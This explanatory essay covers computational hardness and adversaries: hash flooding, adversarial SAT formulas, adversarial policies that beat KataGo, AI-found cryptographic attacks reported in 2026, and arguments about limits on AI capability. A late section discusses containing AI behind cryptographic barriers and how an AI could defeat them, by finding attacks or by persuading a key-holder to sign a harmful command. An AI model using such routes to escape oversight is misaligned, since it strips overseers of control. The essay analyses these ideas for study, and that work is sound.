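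Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach attacked *hash tables* in 2003. A hash table uses a formula to assign each item to a numbered slot, and finds items quickly as long as few share a slot. If the formula takes the last three digits of a number, then 1005, 2005 and 3005 all go into slot 5. Storing n items in one slot takes about n²/2 comparisons. Using 90,000 strings that shared a slot, Crosby and Wallach made the programming language Perl take almost two hours on a task that normally takes under two seconds. They also attacked Bro, a program that monitors networks for intruders. After they had sent it packets for six minutes, at a slower rate than a dial-up modem can manage, Bro was missing up to 71% of its traffic.

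Larry Carter and Mark Wegman had introduced a remedy, *universal hashing*, more than 20 years earlier, in the 1970s. The program secretly picks its formula at random from a family in which any two items share one of m slots with probability at most 1/m. With 90,000 items and as many slots, each item shares its slot with fewer than one other on average, whatever items the attacker sends.

A secret starting value does not protect a hash table if the hash formula uses it badly. In 2012 Jean-Philippe Aumasson, Daniel Bernstein and Martin Boßlet constructed inputs that collide under MurmurHash, a popular formula, whatever the secret starting value. Python and Rust now protect their hash tables with SipHash, which Aumasson and Bernstein designed to prevent such attacks.

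### Formulas that defeat a given SAT program

Sorting and hashing have methods without bad inputs. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for SAT gives wrong answers on some formulas, and Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved in 2005 that an attacker can find such formulas efficiently for infinitely many input lengths. The attacker turns the program against itself:

1. Use the program to search for solutions by fixing the variables one at a time.
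2. Write a formula F that means "there is a satisfiable formula of length n on which this search fails". SAT can express this, because anyone who has such a formula and its solution can run the search and see it fail.
3. For a length at which F is true, run the search on F. If the program answers "unsatisfiable", it is wrong about F. If the search finds a solution, that solution contains another formula on which the search fails.
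4. A failed search always exposes a mistake. The program either rejects a satisfiable formula at the start, or later accepts a formula and rejects both versions with the next variable fixed. In the second case, at least one of those three answers is wrong.

The attacker needs more time than the program, because F has to describe the program's whole computation. A version of the theorem also covers randomized programs. But the bad formulas are specific to each program, and a different program may solve them easily. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out Heuristica, the possible world in which every distribution that an efficient program can sample has some fast algorithm.

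### Adversarial policies in Go

Learned programs can have weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues took a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, and trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

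The attacker plays badly by normal standards and loses to amateurs. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring KataGo has formed. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

Random moves offer little protection, because KataGo misjudges such rings whichever of its usual moves it happens to choose. Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three other defences in 2024, and trained a new attacker against each:

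| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training defenders and attackers in turn | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a vision transformer, a different design | 78% |

The defences stopped some of the earlier attacks, but none had withstood a newly trained attacker when the study appeared at a conference in early 2025. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

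Under the usual rules of Go, which exclude draws, one side has a strategy that wins against every opponent, so the game itself doesn't force these defeats. KataGo lost because its training had not produced a strategy without this weakness, which had gone unnoticed because KataGo played so well against ordinary opponents.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn showed in 2018 that limited computing power alone can prevent a learner from becoming robust to adversaries who change an input slightly to cause a mistake. They studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as pictures into categories.

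"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" proves that, for a broad set of classification tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. In the simplest case, the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a few thousand examples might be enough, but no computer could check every candidate against them.

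They then constructed a classification task whose two categories differ in two ways. One difference is tiny, so a simple linear rule can detect it but an adversary can reverse it with an equally tiny change. The other is much more robust, but it is hidden in the high-dimensional data so that ordinary averages don't reveal it. They proved that no efficient *statistical query* algorithm can learn to use the robust difference. Such an algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, which is enough for many common training methods but not for Gaussian elimination. Later that year, they and Yin Tat Lee constructed a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

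Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that Go or image recognition resembles them. Amateurs can beat KataGo's attacker, which suggests that avoiding this trap doesn't require unusual computing power.

### Cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

In cryptography, the legitimate user chooses the hard instance and the attacker tries to solve it. The user draws a random instance together with its solution, which serves as the secret key. This is safe only if the instance is hard for every efficient algorithm, including unpublished ones. Nobody has proved that any public-key system meets this condition.

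AI systems have recently found several new cryptographic attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. According to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, but nobody had deployed it or adopted it as a standard (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). The AES attack covers seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and needs an impractical amount of data (The Hacker News, 2026).

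The quantum algorithm for structured lattices that Anthropic announced on 30 November also does not break current systems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm has an advantage only when a number called the degree is extremely large, while standard systems use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. For the smallest versions of the two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, CIRG estimates that the attack would require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, based on the refutation of ETH, that take slightly subexponential time on ordinary computers. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

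Other discoveries are still secret. On 2 December, three US government bodies, ONCD, NSA and CISA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but did not name the affected systems. They said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported a faster move to post-quantum systems.

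Outsiders have tried to work out which systems are affected. The same day, the NSA advised operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but it didn't list RSA, which relies on factoring. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that someone has found a way to use ordinary computers to attack 256-bit curves, which protect much of the internet. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi considers the advice weak evidence for this, because the NSA dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 from its own list a decade ago (collected with other responses in int08h (2026), *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*).

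There are also rumours. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", which to cryptographers means weaker than intended. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, John D. Cook (2026) says he has heard that the security of N-bit curves has fallen from N/2 bits to N/3, and that RSA is unaffected. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company was briefed, advises people to assume that both the curves and RSA are affected.

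Elliptic-curve systems use a version of the discrete logarithm problem in which points on a curve replace remainders. The standard attack generates points in a random-looking way until two coincide, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit curve. If the rumour is true, the new attack takes about 2⁸⁵ steps, almost nine trillion times fewer. Cook estimates that one such attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that an algorithm that treats the points as meaningless labels can't do much better than 2¹²⁸ steps, so an attack this fast would have to use properties of the curve itself.

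As of 5 December 2026, the position was roughly as follows:

| Basis of security | Published attacks | Unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring (RSA) | practical only with a large quantum computer | conflicting |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | about 2¹²⁸ steps, or a large quantum computer | about 2⁸⁵ steps |
| Structured lattices (ML-KEM, ML-DSA) | new quantum attack, far too slow at current sizes | no specific ones |
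| AES-128 | impractical attack on seven of ten rounds | no specific ones |

Google's actions fit the reports about P-256. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites. This could still be a precaution. Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

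The absence of a published attack is weaker evidence of security than it used to be. According to a news report that int08h quotes, OpenAI told its researchers to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and SAT. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that Aaronson was "virtually certain" in late November that AI companies were holding back major cryptographic results.

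### Costs and limits for the adversary

An attack on one algorithm requires knowledge of that algorithm. KataGo's attackers could play against a fixed copy as often as they liked. When they tried the same attacking program on two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it won only a few percent of games. A defender can make weaknesses harder to find by keeping the program private or changing it often, though Pelrine's wins show that people who understand a trick can use it against other programs.

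The adversary must also be able to impose the hard instance on an opponent who has to solve it. A hacker can choose what a server receives, but an airline can't choose its rival's timetable, and a Go player can reach a position only through legal moves and the opponent's replies. The opponent may be able to refuse the instance, for example by limiting how many items one request can contain, or avoid having to solve it. A spy who can't break an encrypted message can steal the key from the recipient's phone.

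Many adversaries need to solve the instance themselves. An encrypted message is useless if its recipient can't read it, and a commander who makes a battlefield unpredictable has to fight on it too. Crosby and Wallach didn't need to solve their instances because their attack only had to make the server fail. An adversary could obstruct an opponent this way even in Pessiland, where nobody can efficiently create hard problems together with their answers.

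## What hardness implies for the capability of learned systems

Hardness theorems apply to every possible program, including any that an AI learns or writes. Some writers therefore expect machine intelligence to reach a limit not far above human intelligence. Others reply that people and machines are subject to the same limit, so it can't be used to predict how much their abilities will differ.

### The argument for a ceiling

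The technologist Ramez Naam used complexity to argue that an AI could not rapidly redesign itself into something far more intelligent. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Naam writes that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". If designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, an AI of intelligence 2 that can do two units of work could design only a mind of intelligence √2, or 1.41, about 70% of its own level.

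In this calculation the AI starts from nothing. If it instead keeps its existing abilities and only has to do the work of improving them, going from level N to N + 1 takes 2N + 1 units of work. An AI that does N units a year would then need slightly more than two years for each step, at every level. This rules out an explosion but doesn't impose a ceiling. If reaching level N takes 2ᴺ units in total, however, the step from level 10 to 11 takes 102 years and the step from 20 to 21 takes over 52,000. The conclusion therefore depends on how steeply the required work rises with intelligence, which complexity theory doesn't determine.

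Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, makes a more general argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He objects that predictions about superintelligence rely on the word "intelligence", which, unlike "hardness", has no agreed mathematical meaning. He thinks intractable problems stand in the way of most natural goals and will hold back a superintelligence as they hold back people. His three examples, travelling salesman, SAT and knapsack, are all NP-hard, but they are weak support for this claim because programs often solve large instances of them optimally or nearly optimally.

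A better example might be the choice of what to do next. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* defines a problem whose input is a description of a situation and a list of possible actions, and whose output is a rational action. Some versions of this problem are NP-hard or worse. Since people choose actions all day, either they rarely meet the hard cases or their choices are less than rational. An AI could cope with the hardness in the same two ways.

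### Gwern's premises and replies

Gwern reconstructs the argument as a chain of premises and considers most of them questionable or false. Without the steps that only combine earlier ones, the premises and replies are:

1. *Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.* The proofs concern exact answers on the worst inputs. An agent can approximate, randomize, specialize or change the task. It can also take on tasks that people never attempt, such as working out where any given photograph was taken.
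2. *Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.* One planner solved a satellite-planning formula with about 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, without ever having to undo a guess.
3. *The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.* Growth rates leave out constant factors, and agents can differ enormously in their code, their hardware and the number of computers they control.
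4. *Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.* In a competition, a small lead can win the whole prize. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a major advantage by cutting 1–2% from its costs.
5. *Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term effects.* Small advantages accumulate. From their ratings, Gwern calculates that the 2016 chess program Komodo would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches.
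6. *If each AI has only small effects, so do all AIs together.* Software is easy to copy, so an AI no better than a person could still change the world by running in millions of copies.

For some running times, even a slightly larger task can be out of reach. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps, a million times more computing power adds only 20 to the largest n an agent can handle. If it takes 1.05ⁿ steps, the same increase adds 283, and if it takes n² steps, the largest n grows a thousandfold. Better algorithms can help more than better hardware. The 1985 algorithm for 3-SAT takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, and replacing it with one that takes 1.307ⁿ lets the same computer handle 1.8 times as many variables.

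Animal brains suggest that diminishing returns need not prevent large effects. People have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats. Gwern suspects that each extra neuron helped less than the one before, yet people came to control the planet.

Gwern also quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains just as it limits computers, so robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us to defeat us. P ≠ NP therefore doesn't rule out machines that outperform humans, but this argument doesn't show how much better their heuristics can become. Gwern accepts that a real limit might exist, and thinks finding it would require studying particular tasks and the resources available for them in detail.

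### Training as a hard problem

A learned system gets its heuristics from data, so hardness could also stop it from learning them. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training can be NP-hard for a neural network with only three units. Two of the units each divide the input space with a flat boundary, and the third outputs "yes" if both accept the input. Deciding whether some choice of boundaries classifies every training example correctly is NP-complete.

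The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether n people can be split into two teams so that every committee has members on both. Each training example is a list of who is present. The correct label is "yes" when no one is present, "no" when only one person is, and "yes" when exactly the members of one committee are.

- At least one boundary must reject each person alone. That boundary determines the person's team.
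- Suppose one boundary accepts the empty room but rejects every member of a committee individually. Each member moves the input further in the wrong direction, so the boundary also rejects the whole committee, which is a mistake.
- A network without mistakes therefore gives a valid split into teams. Conversely, any valid split gives such a network.

With three people and a committee for each pair, two people always end up on the same team, so no network with two boundaries gets all seven examples right. Adding a third boundary makes the task easy, because each boundary can reject one person. For n people, n boundaries are enough for any set of committees with at least two members. The theorem is about fitting data with a network of a fixed, very small size, whereas engineers usually train networks with far more units than they need.

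In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that some rules are hard to learn well enough to predict new examples, whatever form the learner's answer takes. With public-key encryption, anyone can produce unlimited training examples by encrypting random bits and pairing each coded message with the bit it hides. A small circuit containing the secret key would label every message correctly, but a learner that predicted the hidden bits noticeably better than chance would break the encryption. So if problems such as factoring are hard, no polynomial-time method can learn every rule that a small logical formula or a shallow neural network can express. Later proofs of this type assume instead that lattice problems are hard, so they would still hold if someone found a fast way to factor numbers.

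These theorems require one method to succeed on every data set, or on every rule in a large class. In practice, engineers train networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the errors. It works well on photographs, speech and text, where partly correct rules make fewer errors. It fails when partly correct rules do no better than chance. For example, the right answer might be whether 50 secret bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. A rule with 49 of the 50 bits correct is right only half the time, so its errors barely show which way to change the weights. But Gaussian elimination finds the secret bits from slightly more than 100 random examples.

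### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that no feasible method can learn human-like cognition from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect samples of situations and the ways people behave in them. Each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

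Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but only polynomially. For example, if five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 5% of the time. With n = 10 and a margin of 1/n², the program has to be right at least 6% of the time. Dr. Ingenia may also fail in most attempts, as long as the chance of success doesn't shrink too fast.

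The "Ingenia Theorem" states that this task is intractable. The proof uses a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara about data in which each input is labeled 0 or 1. The data are guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Hirahara proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which case holds, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. A method that solved Dr. Ingenia's task could distinguish these cases, because one could run it on the data several times and test whether any of the resulting programs beat chance on fresh samples.

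Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this theorem that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it seems. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because if engineers could build these separately and combine them efficiently, they would have solved the intractable problem.

Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the same proof would rule out learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

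Guerzhoy traces the error to the distribution of the data. The introduction describes situations and human responses, but the proof needs a learner that works on any data an efficient program can generate, including the output of cryptographic functions. The proof shows that every learning method fails on some distribution, but the conclusion requires every method to fail on the distribution of human behaviour in particular. Guerzhoy compares this to calling one formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, although the formula might have only two variables per clause.

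The proof might still be repairable. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so some human behaviour may be as hard to predict as encryption. But Guerzhoy points out that the written steps would also be in the data and could make the task much easier. A repair would also need a precise definition of "human-like" and would have to rule out learning methods that happen to suit human data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Children learn to behave like the people around them, which is some evidence that it is, though evolution has given them a head start.

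Even a correct theorem of this type would limit how closely machines can imitate people, not how capable the machines can be. KataGo, for example, plays Go differently from professionals and usually beats them.

### Language models on random 3-SAT

Random formulas can test whether language models reason or only recognize familiar patterns, because a new formula near the satisfiability threshold gives few superficial clues to its answer. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, generated about 5,000 formulas with up to ten variables and between one and 11 clauses per variable. They presented each formula either as lists of numbers or as a puzzle about ordering food for people with different tastes. The models had to find a solution or report that none existed, and a SAT solver checked their answers.

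GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas with very few or very many clauses, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. They also did better on formulas with many solutions. DeepSeek R1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, was more accurate near the threshold than the other four were on easy formulas. The number of solutions made little difference to its accuracy.

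R1's written reasoning resembled the search of a simple SAT solver. It guessed values, worked out their consequences and backtracked after contradictions. Most of its failures were slips, such as stopping before it had tried every branch, checking only 47 of 48 clauses, or treating a variable as fixed after undoing the guess that had fixed it.

The models failed because they made errors in a long but easy calculation, and NP-hardness can't explain any of these failures. Ten variables have only 1,024 assignments, which an ordinary computer can check against 43 clauses in about 44 microseconds. But if each step is correct with probability 99.9%, a chain of 1,000 steps is error-free only 37% of the time. Making errors rarer or catching them afterwards would help, and no theorem rules out either.

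All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's are much stronger. A model with access to a solver also doesn't need to search by itself. It only has to translate the problem into a formula correctly and pass it on, and Hazra and colleagues recommend this combination. The limit is then the solver's, which for random formulas near the threshold is hundreds of variables instead of ten. A good test of current models would therefore use formulas of that size and compare each model's results with and without a solver.

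### The evidence from mathematics

Mathematics used to be an example in favour of a ceiling on what learned systems can do. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, and without a limit on length, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, who wrote that people who can push forward the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work".

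According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI systems have nevertheless become superhuman at solving open problems, and solved dozens within a few months, alone or with people. It reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analyse OpenAI's October release, which indicates how often the model failed. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model solved 63% of those 372 in full (about 6% of all the problems it tried) and special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many candidates. Most of the others are general proofs.

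These successes don't contradict the hardness of proof search, because each theorem is a single instance. Mathematicians also tend to pose questions that connect to existing theory, so a proof can often reuse known methods. And a proof is much easier to check than to find, so a fast solver can be useful even if it is unreliable. If one attempt in 1,000 gives a correct proof and a checker rejects the rest, at least one of 3,000 independent attempts will succeed with probability 95%. Imperfect heuristics are useful on other NP problems for the same reason, since by definition a "yes" answer to any NP problem has a proof that can be checked efficiently.

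The problems that the model didn't solve may be much harder, or may only need more computing time. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, hoped that clearing away the obscure ones would leave difficult problems that mark the limits of our knowledge. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of the problems changed from "open" to "solved" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). If better models keep solving the remaining problems at a similar rate, hardness was not why they had remained unsolved. If progress stops despite much more computing power, the case for a ceiling in mathematics is stronger.

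Success in mathematics may also be weak evidence of success at tasks where nobody can easily check an answer, such as choosing an economic policy. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he expected people who understand the new ideas to find uses for some of them.

### Adams's proposal to contain AI with hard problems

Adams argues that if we are serious about putting obstacles around AI, we should build them from hard problems, as cryptographers do when they make an attacker solve one to read a message. For example, a laboratory's equipment could reject any command without a valid digital signature, so an AI without the key would have to forge one.

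A cryptographic barrier meant to hold back an AI would need hard random instances, like any other cryptographic system, so NP-hardness alone isn't enough. Adams wrote in April 2026 that serious people were mostly not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete. Since then, AI systems have found several new attacks, including those on HAWK and structured lattices. The barrier would have to survive attacks by the AI it is meant to hold back, and that AI might be better at finding them than the barrier's designers.

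An AI could also get around a hard problem without solving it. Gwern notes that the NSA has read protected messages by intercepting computers in the post, planting flaws in software and stealing keys, and concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important parts of a system's security. In the laboratory, the AI might persuade someone with the key to sign a harmful command. Signatures and encryption can make particular actions much harder, but they can't protect against an authorized person's mistake. Adams admits to having no exact translation of cryptography into AI safety.

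### Forecasts and guarantees

Some limits would remain even if P = NP. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days. Extra intelligence can't make up for the missing information. An agent that can influence the system may have an easier task, because small pushes can also have large effects.

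Hardness also limits what training can guarantee. If P ≠ NP, neither training nor a human programmer can produce a fast SAT program that is always right. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "general intelligence" is meaningful only relative to a stated distribution of tasks, a measure of success and a budget of resources. An arbitrarily small change in the distribution can then make an agent lose its status as general. But if at most 1% of the probability moves to other tasks, the agent's success rate falls by at most one percentage point, so it loses that status only if it was already close to the pass mark.

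Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify which agents are general, and that agents can't reliably certify themselves. Like the worst-case hardness of SAT, the theorem applies to the whole class, so engineers might still be able to verify a particular agent, especially one they had designed to be verified.

An AI system has proved a limit of this kind. Its proof, one of the October results that Leech and colleagues describe, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. No future AI will be able to do so either, however intelligent it is. But many individual equations are easy to decide. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5.
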